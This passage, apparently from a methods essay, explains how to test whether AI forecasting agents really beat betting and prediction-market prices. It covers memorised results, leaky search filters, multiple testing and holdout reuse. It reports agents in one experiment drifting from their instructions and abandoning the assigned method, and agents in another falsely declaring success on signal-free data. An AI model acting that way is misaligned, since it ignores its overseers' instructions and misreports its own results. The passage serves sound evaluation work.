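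An agent could also use its memory of the results in less obvious ways. It might try several reasonable models and keep the one that favours City. Or it might remember no scores at all, only that the season was unusual. Matches in 2023–24 averaged 3.28 goals, compared with a historical 2.67, and 82 of the 380 ended in draws, compared with a usual 97. If the market priced every draw at the historical rate of 25.5%, an agent that lowered every draw probability to the actual 21.6% would improve its log loss by about 0.004 per match, which is close to the lead a tester hopes to find.

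Grady and colleagues told the agents to follow a rules-based strategy and warned that breaking this rule would get them banned and wipe out their bankroll. They found no sign in the agents' records that any had used remembered results. An agent that did so would probably have kept adjusting its strategy to fit the next results, but most of these agents barely changed theirs. Their heavy losses also suggest that memory was not helping much. This last argument doesn't apply to an agent that appears to beat the market, which is where a tester most needs reassurance. Grady and colleagues plan to switch to live matches once models start to perform well.

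### Disguised horses

Disguising the records makes it harder for agents to use results they remember. Xie and colleagues replaced the names of horses, jockeys and trainers with codes, and calendar dates with day numbers. They also cut the agents off from the internet.

The disguise was incomplete, because the researchers could work out the date on which the test began by comparing the visible day numbers and racecourse codes with the official racing calendar. Of the 360 races they then checked, 350 had visible details that matched only one race at that course on that day. An agent that had memorised both the calendar and the results could in principle have identified nearly every race.

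The researchers searched 431 runs in which agents wrote forecasting programs, covering the agents' messages, their reasoning where it was available, their data requests and their saved programs. They found no run in which an agent converted a day number into a date or recalled a result. Agents mentioned racecourse names in six runs, always in general discussion, and calendar dates in four, all of them invented by the model.

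In a second check, the researchers scrambled the data by giving the fields meaningless names, replacing categories with arbitrary tokens and transforming the numbers. Log gain fell by 0.011 for Claude Opus 5, 0.063 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.135 for GLM-5.3-Flash. These falls aren't evidence that the models relied on memory, because the scrambling also hid what each field meant. The small drop for Claude Opus 5 is mildly reassuring, though the strongest models undid part of the scrambling. Claude Opus 5, for instance, recognised past finishing positions because no two horses in a race shared one.

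The audit is more convincing because a saved program produced every forecast. An agent could use remembered results only by writing them into the code, where a reader could find them. The tennis agents' 122 corrections were also visible in the code. A model that forecasts each race directly leaves no such trace, and the researchers have not yet searched the direct forecasts for recalled results.

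### Leakage in the agent's own code

An agent can also accidentally cause label leakage, in which the result that a model is supposed to predict gets into the model's inputs or training. For example, a feature meant to measure a team's form over its last five matches might include the match that the model is about to forecast.

Grady and colleagues found label leakage in seven of their 25 runs. In the run whose backtest reported a return of 9,858%, the agent had calibrated the model's probabilities using all its training data, including the matches it then used as a test.

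Label leakage, unlike a language model's memory of past results, can't help an agent in a replay that withholds each result until after the bets are placed. In KellyBench, code that needed a match's result didn't have it when the agent placed its bets. Remembered results would still have been available, because they are stored in the language model. A tester who controls when results are released therefore needs to worry less about bugs in the agent's backtest, though these can still lead the agent to choose bad models.

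### Searches that return later pages

An agent that forecasts past events often needs old news, and a search engine with a date filter is the obvious way to get it. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested such filters on nearly 400 questions whose answers were already known. The table shows how often at least one page returned for a question contained information from after the cutoff date.

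| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Important information from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

A model given documents free of leaks had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. Its score was 0.10 when the documents revealed much or all of the answer, which would make it look like an excellent forecaster to anyone who saw only that score.

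Later information gets through the filter in four main ways. Publishers update old pages, many pages link to newer stories, and some pages have the wrong date. An updated page that still doesn't mention an event also suggests that the event never happened. Later material was more common for older cutoffs, probably because those pages had been online for longer. For cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, more than 46% of pages contained it.

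*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for Nihon Hidankyo, limited to the first nine months of 2024, that returned a page dated 14 January mentioning the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. The order of the results may also hint at later events, even if every page is old. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before the pandemic gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of then.

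Telling the model to ignore anything after the cutoff doesn't solve the problem because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably tell when their own knowledge dates from. In a stock-ranking task in *TEMPO* (2026), two models given only such an instruction had leakage rates of 5.4% and 12.7%, and cited closing prices from after the cutoff. The second model also had higher raw accuracy than models under tighter control, which the paper attributes to those citations. Special training to respect the cutoff reduced leakage to between 0.6% and 3.7% across several tasks, but even that much matters when the lead being measured is small.

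The safest source is a copy of the web from before the event. It can't contain later updates if it was actually saved then.

### Why a fixed price doesn't help

None of these leaks involves changing the price. Nobody can now change the closing line for a match played in 2023, and that line may be as accurate as a forecast can be. But it reflects only what bettors knew before kick-off, so an agent that knows the score will beat it easily.

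An agent can appear to beat the market by remembering only a few results. Suppose the market's average log loss is 0.971, as in one KellyBench run, and an agent copies the market on 376 of the season's 380 matches but remembers the results of the other four and gives each a 95% probability. Its log loss on those four is 0.05, so its average over the season is about 0.01 lower than the market's. That is twice the 0.005 lead that would be impressive in a model that doesn't remember any results.

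A holdout of past matches doesn't detect whether the language model memorized their results in training. The tester can withhold those matches from the agent, but can't remove them from the model's training data. A better check is to compare matches from before and after the end of that data. If the agent leads the market by 0.01 on the earlier matches and trails it by 0.02 on the later ones, the most likely explanation is that the model memorized the earlier results.

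### Two live tests at the 2026 World Cup

A live test uses events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't remember the results or read web pages published afterward. Two groups each ran a live test on all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. In both tests, language models with web search forecast the matches directly instead of building a forecasting model. Both groups used a Brier score that adds up the squared errors for a home win, a draw and an away win. This score runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast that gives all three outcomes equal chances scores 0.667.

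WC2026-Agents, the benchmark from *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, and *LLM-SoccerArena* set their times differently.

| | WC2026-Agents | *LLM-SoccerArena* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 | 7 |
| Forecast | About 24 hours before kick-off | 2 hours before kick-off |
| Price | Opening lines, mostly from one bookmaker | Closing odds, median of 15 to 25 bookmakers |
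| Timing favours | Agents | Market, slightly |
| Market's Brier score | 0.4688 | 0.498 |
| Best agent's Brier score | 0.4705 (Claude) | 0.497 (Gemini) |

In WC2026-Agents, the market narrowly had the best Brier score. The knockout odds were opening lines, which bookmakers generally publish well before the eve of a match, so the agents could read later news and odds. Their probabilities for a win by the first-named team had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's, so they may have been repeating a newer version of the price that the benchmark scored them against. But opening lines aren't always far out of date. For Brazil against Japan, the benchmark's odds implied chances of 55%, 25% and 20%, while one agent cited a market price of 56%, 25% and 19%.

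The results varied by stage and scoring rule. In the knockout matches, three of the four agents had better Brier scores than the market, at 0.425, 0.428 and 0.429 against 0.431. In the group stage, Gemini beat the market by 0.001. The benchmark's written summary, which puts the market ahead in both stages, is therefore wrong. On log loss, Grok and Claude beat the market over the whole tournament, by 0.004 and 0.001. All these leads are tiny and could easily be luck. The agents also had a timing advantage, so the tournament gives no good reason to think they would have beaten a market price from the same moment.

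*LLM-SoccerArena* compared its agents' final forecasts, made before most teams had announced their line-ups, with closing odds that could reflect those announcements. Gemini still finished 0.001 ahead of the market, with a 95% interval from 0.008 ahead to 0.006 behind. The other six models scored between 0.500 and 0.529, all worse than the closing odds. Gemini's result is consistent with matching the market, which a model can do by finding the odds online. The models' explanations mentioned odds or markets 60 percentage points more often with web search than without it.

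On the same 104 matches, one bookmaker's early odds scored 0.469 and a consensus of closing odds scored 0.498. This is puzzling because later prices should be more accurate, and the gap of 0.029 is far too large for timing to explain. The market's favourite also won 71 matches in the first study and 66 in the second.

The most likely cause is a difference in how the results were recorded, the last item on the timeline. Bets on a football match normally settle on the score after 90 minutes, so a knockout match that is level then counts as a draw even if one team wins in extra time. *LLM-SoccerArena* records results this way. WC2026-Agents is meant to as well, but its description of knockout results covers penalty shootouts and doesn't mention goals in extra time. If it recorded about five extra-time wins by favourites as ordinary wins, that would explain both the better score and the five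 more correct picks. The agents' scores would improve in much the same way, so the comparison within each study would change little, but comparing an agent from one study with the market from the other would be badly misleading.

Neither study compares a forecast with a price from the same moment. *LLM-SoccerArena* nearly has the data to do so, because it stored forecasts from 24 hours and 2 hours before each match, and its odds supplier keeps historical snapshots. Scoring each forecast against the odds when it was requested would show whether the models add any information to the price. Comparing the forecasts with the closing odds would then show how much news the models missed.

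### The cost of waiting

Live tests are slow. A Premier League season has 38 rounds of ten matches, so a loop that waited for a new round before each experiment would need nine months to run 38 experiments. Karpathy's *autoresearch* runs that many in just over three hours. Ten matches would also be far too few to judge whether a change improved the model.

*Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes live tournaments as taking months to give a noisy result. The news, the questions and the competitors all change in the meantime, so nobody can rerun an old version of the agent for comparison. FutureSearch therefore develops its agent on 1,907 questions that have already been settled. Each comes with tens of thousands of web pages saved before the answer was known, and the server returns nothing dated after the simulated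 present. One pass takes hours and costs about $2,000.

FutureSearch reports that rankings from these replays track rankings from live questions. It also accepts that a team can overfit a benchmark by using it repeatedly, and treats live tournaments as the real test. At the time of writing, its agent ranked first of 163 in one such tournament. The tournament's organisers scored that result, so it is better evidence than replays run by the company, which has an interest in presenting its method as sound.

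Saved web pages stop an agent from looking up the answer, but its model may have already learned the answer in training. FutureSearch argues that real outcomes can't contaminate the test because the future appears in no training data. That holds only until a newer model is trained on data that include those outcomes. A question settled in March 2026 is safe for a model whose training data end in February, but may be useless for one trained that summer. Testers can keep most of the speed of replaying past events if they use only events from after a model's training data end, though they have to replace the questions with every new model.

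The tester can let an automated research loop search quickly on past matches, despite the risks of using them, then freeze the finished program and record its forecasts for matches still to come. How long this live test takes depends on the sport. Japan's main racing authority holds about 3,454 races a year, so a live repeat of JockeyBench's 324 races would take about five weeks, while 380 Premier League matches take a whole season. The tester can run several frozen programs side by side on the same matches. But if the agent sees the results and revises its program, the new version must be tested on new matches.

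## How many events and how many attempts

Even a season-long live test may be too short to show whether a model has a real lead. The fourth premise is that a tester can measure the lead on a feasible number of events. The number needed depends on the size of the lead, how far the model's forecasts are from the price, and how many other models the agent tried first.

### Comparing scores event by event

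The tester should take the difference between the model's score and the market price's score on each event, then average these differences. This removes most of the effect of luck, because an upset worsens both scores.

Suppose a tennis player's true chance of winning is 80%, the market price implies 80%, and the model estimates 85%. The price's Brier score is 0.04 if the player wins and 0.64 if not, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The model's score is better than the price's by 0.0175 if the player wins and worse by 0.0825 if not, so the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.04. If the tester scored the model on one set of such matches and the price on another, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.37, and the test would need about 85 times as many matches for the same precision.

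Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give the general formula. If the price is *b*, the model's forecast is *p* and the true probability is *q*, the variance of the Brier lead on one event is

4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)²

The lead therefore varies only as much as the model's forecasts differ from the price. If the forecasts differ from the price by 5 percentage points on each of 380 evenly matched contests, the standard error of the average lead is about 0.0026.

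### How many events a lead needs

Testers usually want enough events for a real lead of a given size to pass a 5% significance test 80% of the time. That 80% is called the power of the test. The number of independent events required is

*n* = 6.18 × 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)² ÷ lead²

The 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)². A one-sided 5% test needs a result 1.645 standard errors above zero, and adding 0.842 gives the test 80% power. The second column below uses Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's assumptions of even chances and a typical disagreement of 15 points.

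| True Brier lead | Events needed if forecasts are 15 points from the price | Events needed if every disagreement is justified | Size of disagreement in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 139,000 | about 6,200 | 3 points |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | about 1,240 | 7 points |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | about 620 | 10 points |
| 0.02 | 348 | about 310 | 14 points |

Fifteen points is a large disagreement with an accurate price. A model that was right every time it disagreed by that much would lead by 0.15², or 0.0225. If it leads by only 0.005, most of its disagreement is error, which adds noise. The third column shows the best case, in which the lead equals the squared disagreement. Combining a model with the price, as Benter did, brings it closer to this case by removing much of the unjustified disagreement.

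In the best case, the number of matches needed is about 12.4 divided by the lead in log loss. A lead of 0.005 therefore needs about 2,470 matches, or six and a half Premier League seasons. Closing line value can produce a result after a few dozen bets only because it relies on the assumption that the closing price is correct.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest concentrating on markets where the agent clearly disagrees with the price. This would increase the average lead but wouldn't make the test more sensitive. Events where the agent's forecast is close to the price add almost nothing to the total lead or its variance, so dropping them barely changes the significance.

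A real comparison took even longer than the best case suggests. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with closing odds on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds had a better Brier score, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 with 95% confidence, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games, or four seasons. The method allows for checking the result after every game, so its intervals are wider than ordinary ones.

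### Events that share their luck

The formulas above assume that events are independent. Several markets on the same election are not, and neither are bets on the result and the number of goals in one match. If *m* events fall on each day and their leads have a correlation of *r*, then *n* events provide as much evidence as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With ten football matches a day and a correlation of 0.05, a season of 380 matches counts as about 262. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 state results in a US presidential election count as about two.

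To allow for this, the tester can add up the leads for each day, or each election, and calculate the standard error from those totals. This method needs many days. JockeyBench's 324 races took place on only ten days, so the standard error would be rough.

### Sealed forecasts and simulated results

A long test needs records that nobody can alter. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark, Foresight Arena, an agent runs its forecasts and a secret random number through a hash function, which produces a short code. Nobody can practically recover the forecasts from the code or find different forecasts that produce the same code. The agent publishes the code on a public blockchain before the deadline and reveals the forecasts and the secret number afterwards. A program on the blockchain recomputes the code and rejects forecasts that don't match.

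The seal stops an agent from changing its forecasts or copying a competitor's, but a developer can still enter 200 agents under different addresses and advertise the best one. The public record shows each address's whole history, but not who owns the address.

Foresight Arena's published leaderboard is simulated. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov explain that the names on it, such as claude-opus-4-5 and gpt-5-2, are placeholders and that live results will follow. The simulation covers 50 rounds of seven markets. Three of its agents base their forecasts on the true probabilities, so they have information that the simulated market lacks. They finished with Brier leads of 0.0034 to 0.0049, but the standard errors were about 0.0036 and none of the leads was statistically significant. A year of real results could easily look the same, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the agents had no useful information.

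### The best of 200 useless models

So far the tester has judged one model, but an automated research loop can produce hundreds. Suppose an agent tests 200 independent candidates whose true lead is zero. On average, ten will pass a 5% test, and the largest measured lead will be about 2.7 standard errors above zero.

| Candidates with no edge | Average best result, in standard errors | Chance that at least one passes a 5% test | Standard errors needed to keep that chance at 5% |
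|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 40% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 92% | 3.1 |
| 200 | 2.7 | over 99.99% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | nearly 100% | 3.9 |

With the standard error of 0.0026 from the earlier example, the best of 200 candidates would appear to lead the price by 0.007 over a season by chance alone. Raising the threshold to 3.5 standard errors prevents most such mistakes, but the test then needs about three times as many events to detect a real lead. Dominus made a similar correction when testing 527 sets of ForecastBench forecasts.

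The problem is smaller when the candidates' scores are correlated. Two versions of a model that differ in one setting will score almost the same, so trying both counts as little more than one attempt. If every pair of the 200 candidates has a correlation of 0.5, the best score averages 1.9 standard errors above zero, and the chance that at least one candidate passes falls to about 65%. At a correlation of 0.9, the best score averages 0.9 standard errors above zero, and the chance falls to about 21%.

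*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) applied this reasoning to an AI agent that designed stock-trading strategies. The system recorded all 102 trials and calculated how well the best would probably have done if none had any merit. This threshold depends on the spread of the trials' scores as well as their number, so near-duplicate trials raise it less than distinct ones.

The agent's best strategy had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of 1.69 in 2017–2021, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks. But the best of 102 worthless strategies would be expected to reach 1.21 by chance, and 1.69 was not significantly higher. From 2022 to 2025 the strategy returned 4.7%, while holding the stocks returned 40.8%. Gencay also showed that accounting for the number of trials does not protect against leakage. A strategy that used the next day's returns had a Sharpe ratio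 of about 35 and passed the test easily.

### Why loops are worse than lotteries

The table assumes that the agent draws its candidates independently and picks the best. A loop that keeps every improvement can overfit far more, because the gains it makes by chance add up.

Suppose an agent tries 200 useless adjustments, each affecting a different group of matches and equally likely to help or hurt the score by chance. It keeps the 100 or so that helped. The combined gain will be about eight standard errors, compared with 2.7 for the best of 200 separate models. The tennis loop's corrections for individual tournaments accumulated in a similar way. No reasonable allowance for the number of attempts would rule out a gain of eight standard errors, so the tester has to judge the finished model on events the search did not use.

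### Agents that judge their own searches

Testers may want to ask the agent whether it has found anything real. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) measured how reliable the answer would be. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. It could make up to 40 calls to run code or test models, then had to say whether its model would beat the historical average return in later months.

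In 110 of the samples, none of the predictors had any connection with returns. The agents still declared success in 16% to 44% of these samples. A conventional regression test, corrected for the number of predictors it examined, made the same mistake in 8%. Liu then added a sentence to the instructions telling the three commercial agents to declare success only if they would reject the hypothesis that returns were unpredictable at the 5% level, after accounting for every model they had tried.

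| | False successes, original instructions | False successes, with 5% rule | Real signals found, original instructions | Real signals found, with 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
| Conventional test | 8% | – | 56% | – |

The figures for Sol and Terra under the original instructions come from a second set of runs. The real signal was weak, explaining 1% of the variation in returns. The rule made Sol and Terra too cautious. A conventional test with a 1% false-positive rate would have found about 25% of the signals, more than either of them found.

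The agents' confidence also depended on how Liu described earlier research. In a separate experiment that used the same data in both conditions, Terra declared success in 34% of samples when told that prediction was very unlikely to work, and in 87% when told that earlier research had found a real signal.

Searching for an edge over an efficient market is much like searching Liu's no-signal samples, because nearly every idea is worthless but some look good by chance. Suppose one search in ten has a real edge to find, and Claude Opus 5.5 performs as it did for Liu. Only about one in five of its reported successes would be real under the original instructions, compared with about three in five under the 5% rule.

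The comparison is limited because Liu's agents had to beat a historical average. When the data contain a signal, that is much easier than beating a closing line. Each sample also contained at most one simple predictor, so the agents had little chance to benefit from more inventive models.

Liu also took the decision away from the agent and tested its model on 360 later months. False successes fell to 5% or less, but even with 30 years of data, the test detected only 25% to 28% of the real signals for the commercial agents.

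### The Philadelphia Fed's log and holdout

Shin's experiment at the Philadelphia Fed has a complete log of the agent's 661 attempts to combine growth forecasts. For each attempt, the log lists the error, a short description of the idea, and whether the agent kept the change, discarded it or crashed. The agent kept 149 changes, discarded 504 and crashed eight times.

The agents also drifted from their instructions, according to the log. Shin had asked them to tune one method and not to combine it with others, but had also encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled. The second run ended with a different method, which ranked the forecasters by recent accuracy and then corrected for the latest error. A program could have rejected a change to the wrong file, but it couldn't have detected that the agent had abandoned the intended method.

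Nearly all of the second run's 19% gain on the holdout came from the error correction, since an earlier version without it gained only 1%. If the methods were no better than the simple average, a result at least as good as the second run's over the whole holdout would arise by chance about 13% of the time, and one at least as good as the first run's 5% gain about 18% of the time. These probabilities would be higher if they accounted for Shin having tested three scripts. Leaving out the four pandemic quarters of 2020 raises the second run's gain to 26% and the first run's to 14%, but the probabilities are still about 11% for the second run and 23% for the first.

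The third run had lost to the average on the holdout, but it beat the average by 4% when Shin rebuilt the dataset from newer official figures. A result that changes sign this easily is weak evidence about the method. Shin also warns that the agent's language model may remember events from the holdout years, and that a holdout becomes part of the search if researchers keep consulting it.

### Asking the holdout more than once

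Using a holdout only once is safe but wasteful, because a promising model may fail for a reason that the agent could fix. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reusing a holdout. The tester tells the agent only whether a candidate passed, not its score. This way the agent can learn very little about the holdout, and the tester can count every sequence of answers the agent might have received and divide the 5% error allowance among those sequences.

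The researchers tested the method on agents that improved a program for classifying forest types. Under ordinary rules for keeping changes, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were useless or harmful. The new method accepted no such changes in 60 runs. With a holdout of 2,000 examples, it raised final accuracy by 7.02 percentage points, compared with 7.04 for simply keeping the best candidate. But under that simpler rule, the reused holdout overstated the gain by 0.43 points. An error of that size is minor for a seven-point gain but would matter a great deal in measuring a lead over a closing line.

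The same idea applies to a forecasting model. Suppose the tester allows ten pass-or-fail queries and stops at the first pass. The agent reaches a new query only if every earlier one failed, so there are ten possible tests, and each gets a tenth of the 5% allowance. The holdout must be about 1.9 times as large as for a single query. If the agent may continue after a pass, there are 1,023 possible tests, and the holdout must be about 3.6 times as large as for a single query.

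### Watching a live test

A tester who checks a live test repeatedly and stops when the result looks good will also find false leads. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%.

A betting test lets the tester check the results as often as they like. The tester gives the model an imaginary £1 to bet at fair odds, in proportion to its probabilities. If the market price is right, no betting method has an expected gain, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. If the model's true log loss is 0.005 per match lower than the market's, reaching £20 takes about 600 matches on average (ln 20 ÷ 0.005).

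This is far fewer than 2,470 because the betting test rejects a narrower claim, that the price is exactly right. If that claim were true, a model that disagreed with the price would lose money, so even a modest gain is evidence against it. A known bias in the odds could also produce the gain, so the tester should recalibrate the price first. If events on the same day affect one another, the tester should split the money among them instead of reinvesting it after each one.

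*Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) used a similar betting test on AI agents that search for patterns in Chinese share prices. A program that the agents could not alter tested each pattern only on market data from after its submission. The test allowed for 2,000 candidates, and the first had to turn £1 into the equivalent of £40,000 to be accepted. In tests lasting seven to ten years, the program accepted an average of 11.7 patterns that were too weak to be useful. Three looser rules accepted between 86 and 196 when a simple script proposed the patterns.

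The strict test took about 500 trading days to approve a genuine pattern, and the resulting portfolio earned less relative to its risk than one built by accepting every pattern after a short trial.

### A procedure and its costs

A tester can combine these methods in six steps. The figures below assume a football model that has a true log loss lead of 0.005 over the price and whose disagreements with the price are all justified, so a real model would usually need more matches.

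1. Before the search, choose the price, the way of removing the margin, the scoring rule and the smallest lead worth finding. This takes little time, but the tester gives up the chance to switch to a more flattering measure later.
2. Give the agent a private development period, such as all seasons up to 2022, and let it run as many experiments as it likes. None of those matches can count towards the verdict.
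3. Have a program log every attempt, including crashes, abandoned runs and other agents working on the same problem. Storage costs almost nothing, but somebody has to read the log to find leakage or drift.
4. Allow up to ten pass-or-fail queries to a holdout, and stop at the first pass. This takes about 4,700 matches, compared with 2,470 for a single query. Europe's five biggest leagues play roughly 1,750 matches a season, so the holdout would cover nearly three seasons. Some of them will probably predate the end of the language model's training data, so a pass only earns the model a live test.
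5. Freeze the program and write down when the live test will end, for example when the imaginary £1 reaches £20 or after one season, whichever comes first. A model that is merely unlucky will fail.
6. Run the live test. It costs up to a year, during which the agent can't improve the program under test.

A test on one season of matches in the five leagues would detect a lead of 0.005 about 96% of the time, a lead of 0.002 about 72% of the time and a lead of 0.001 about 37% of the time. The hundreds of candidates the agent discarded don't affect these figures or the 5% limit on false alarms, because nobody used the new matches to choose the finalist.

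The target rises with the number of finalists. If ten frozen programs enter the live test together, each must reach £200 instead of £20, which takes about 1,060 matches on average instead of 600. The same applies to a developer who enters a revised program every year until one passes. Each new version starts again with £1, and the log should record how many versions came before it.

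## Questions outside sport

The fifth premise is that prices exist for the questions that matter. Prices work well as a yardstick in sport because there are thousands of similar events, the results are quick and clear, people bet a lot of money on the big matches, and betting closes at a natural moment. Most other subjects lack at least one of these features.

| Subject | Similar events | Results | Money in the market | Natural closing time |
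|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interest-rate decisions | Eight scheduled a year | Clear, same day | A lot | Yes |
| Company earnings | Hundreds each quarter | Clear | Little | Yes |
| Elections | Few, and linked to one another | Usually clear | A lot | Yes |
| World events with a deadline, such as a resignation | Few alike | Sometimes disputed | Varies widely | No |
| Health and climate | Many possible | Clear, but often revised | Very little | Sometimes |

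Even on prediction markets, most of the money is bet on sport. The head of the forecasting company FutureSearch writes in Asterisk (2026) that sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume. On Polymarket, over 80% of volume is on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections. By the essay's count, 6,797 of about 194,000 markets are potentially useful to anyone other than the bettors. In the group covering inflation, recessions and similar news, 85% of the money was bet on US interest rates, which futures markets and professional economists already forecast.

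In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, but they attracted only about $8,000 each. A tester has no particular reason to trust prices from markets that small. The price in one implied a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 a week before the Omicron variant hit, and they did, though a single miss at 3% proves little.

### How accurate prediction-market prices are

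Prices on Kalshi are informative, but they are too high for unlikely events. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events, using prices from the last ten days before each market closed. Prices became more accurate as the close approached. But buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit.

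Contracts lost about 20% on average, but someone who bought both a Yes contract and its matching No contract would lose only the fees, because the pair costs $1 and pays $1. The average is low because it gives cheap and expensive contracts equal weight, and a third of the prices were 10 cents or less.

For a tester, the bias matters more under log loss than under the Brier score. If buyers of 5-cent contracts lose 60% of their money on average, those contracts win about 2% of the time. A model that copied the market but changed 5% to 2% would beat it on those contracts by 0.0009 in expected Brier score and by 0.012 in expected log loss. The log loss gain is more than twice the 0.005 that would be an impressive lead in football.

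The bias also depends on the subject and the time left. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate a slope for each combination of the two. The slope is the number by which a price's log-odds must be multiplied to match the results, so a slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%. The table shows the probability that Le's Kalshi slopes imply for a 70-cent contract, leaving out a second correction for prices that are too high or too low overall.

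| Subject | 12 to 24 hours left | 1 week to 1 month left | Over 1 month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 71% | 74% | 81% |
| Finance and economics | 70% | 77% | 73% |
| Weather | 68% | 73% | 76% |

Sports prices are nearly right on the last day, while political prices are too close to 50% at almost every horizon. Le found the same bias in political prices on Polymarket. The individual figures are rough, because about half of the variation between slopes is probably noise and many political contracts depend on the same election. But if the true chance behind a 70-cent political price is 83%, a model that made only this correction would beat the price by 0.017 in Brier score, with no knowledge of politics. Recalibrating the price therefore matters more for politics than for football.

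Choosing markets with more money in them doesn't reliably solve the problem. On Kalshi, the prices of large political trades were less accurate than those of small ones, though Le could not confirm this on Polymarket. The *Asterisk* essay found that higher volume was associated with better accuracy in markets lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of its sample. It found no significant relationship in shorter markets, perhaps because much of the money came from a few people or from bettors who knew little.

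The evidence on economic statistics is more encouraging. Central Banking's *Fed paper touts prediction market data for monetary policy* describes a Federal Reserve study in which prediction markets forecast economic data at least as well as surveys and financial instruments did. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports another in which Kalshi beat professional forecasters. But a perfect record of picking the outcome doesn't show that the probabilities were right.

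### Markets without a closing time

Suppose people are trading on whether a president will leave office by 31 December. If the president resigns on 10 June, the price jumps to 99 cents within minutes, and the last price before the market closes only reflects that news. The tester needs an earlier price, and an obvious method is to count back from the day the market settled. The *Asterisk* essay uses prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement.

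Counting back from the settlement date relies on hindsight, because that date depends on the answer. Suppose many presidents each have a 5% chance of leaving office in any month, and a market correctly prices the chance that each leaves by the end of the year. The price starts at 46% and falls to 5% by December for those still in office. A tester who takes the price one month before settlement records 5% for every president who stays, because those markets settle at the deadline. Recorded prices above 5% come only from presidents who left early, so all of those markets settled Yes and their accurate prices look far too low. An agent could appear to beat the market by changing every price above 5% to 100%.

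This may exaggerate Le's slopes, since Le also counts back from each contract's close, but it probably doesn't explain them entirely. When Le pooled all horizons, which should remove the effect, political contracts priced at 75 cents still paid out about 89% of the time.

Alur and colleagues compared their AI system's forecasts with market prices on five dates spread between each market's opening and its actual settlement, and told the system only the original deadline. Because the dates were the same for both, neither the forecast nor the price reflected newer information. But the sample included only markets that settled during a seven-week period in 2025. A market with a December deadline could be included only if something settled the question early. Early settlement usually means the answer is Yes, so the sample would favour a forecaster that leans towards Yes.

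A safer rule is to set the forecast dates before anyone knows the answers. For example, the tester could record the agent's forecast and the price for every open market on the first of each month, then wait for all of them to settle. The recorded price then replaces the closing line as the benchmark.

### The cost of tied-up money

Distant deadlines also distort the price, because traders can't use their money elsewhere while they hold a contract. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening within three years, and savings accounts pay 4% a year. If Yes costs 10 cents, No costs 90 cents and pays 98 cents on average, a gain of 8.9%. A savings account would pay 12.5% over the three years. Traders who know the true chance therefore have no reason to buy No until the Yes price is above about 13 cents. With ten days left, that threshold is only 2.1 cents.

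The reverse happens with likely events. A contract with a 98% chance of paying out in three years can fall to 87 cents before it is worth buying. Long-dated prices therefore tend to be too close to 50%. Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier research on InTrade, a former prediction market, which found this pattern in long-dated contracts but not in those close to settlement. An exchange can remove most of the distortion by paying interest on the money in open positions.

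Interest can't explain the bias that Bürgi and colleagues found, because it is negligible over ten days. Their model reproduces the pattern if traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found a related bias in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, with traders buying too many Yes contracts in markets that mostly settled No.

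A tester could correct long-dated prices using past markets that had the same time left until settlement, but few such markets have settled for questions several years away.

### AI systems compared with the price

Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater built the AIA Forecaster for questions on politics, economics and technology. Several agents research a question separately, and a supervisor agent then searches for facts that would settle their disagreements. A final formula moves the probability away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious. That formula alone improved the Brier score on 498 ForecastBench questions from 0.114 to 0.108.

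The system was less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two beat the market's Brier score by about 0.005. If the political prices in the sample were too close to 50% by as much as those Le found on Kalshi, recalibrating them could have improved the Brier score as much without any AI system.

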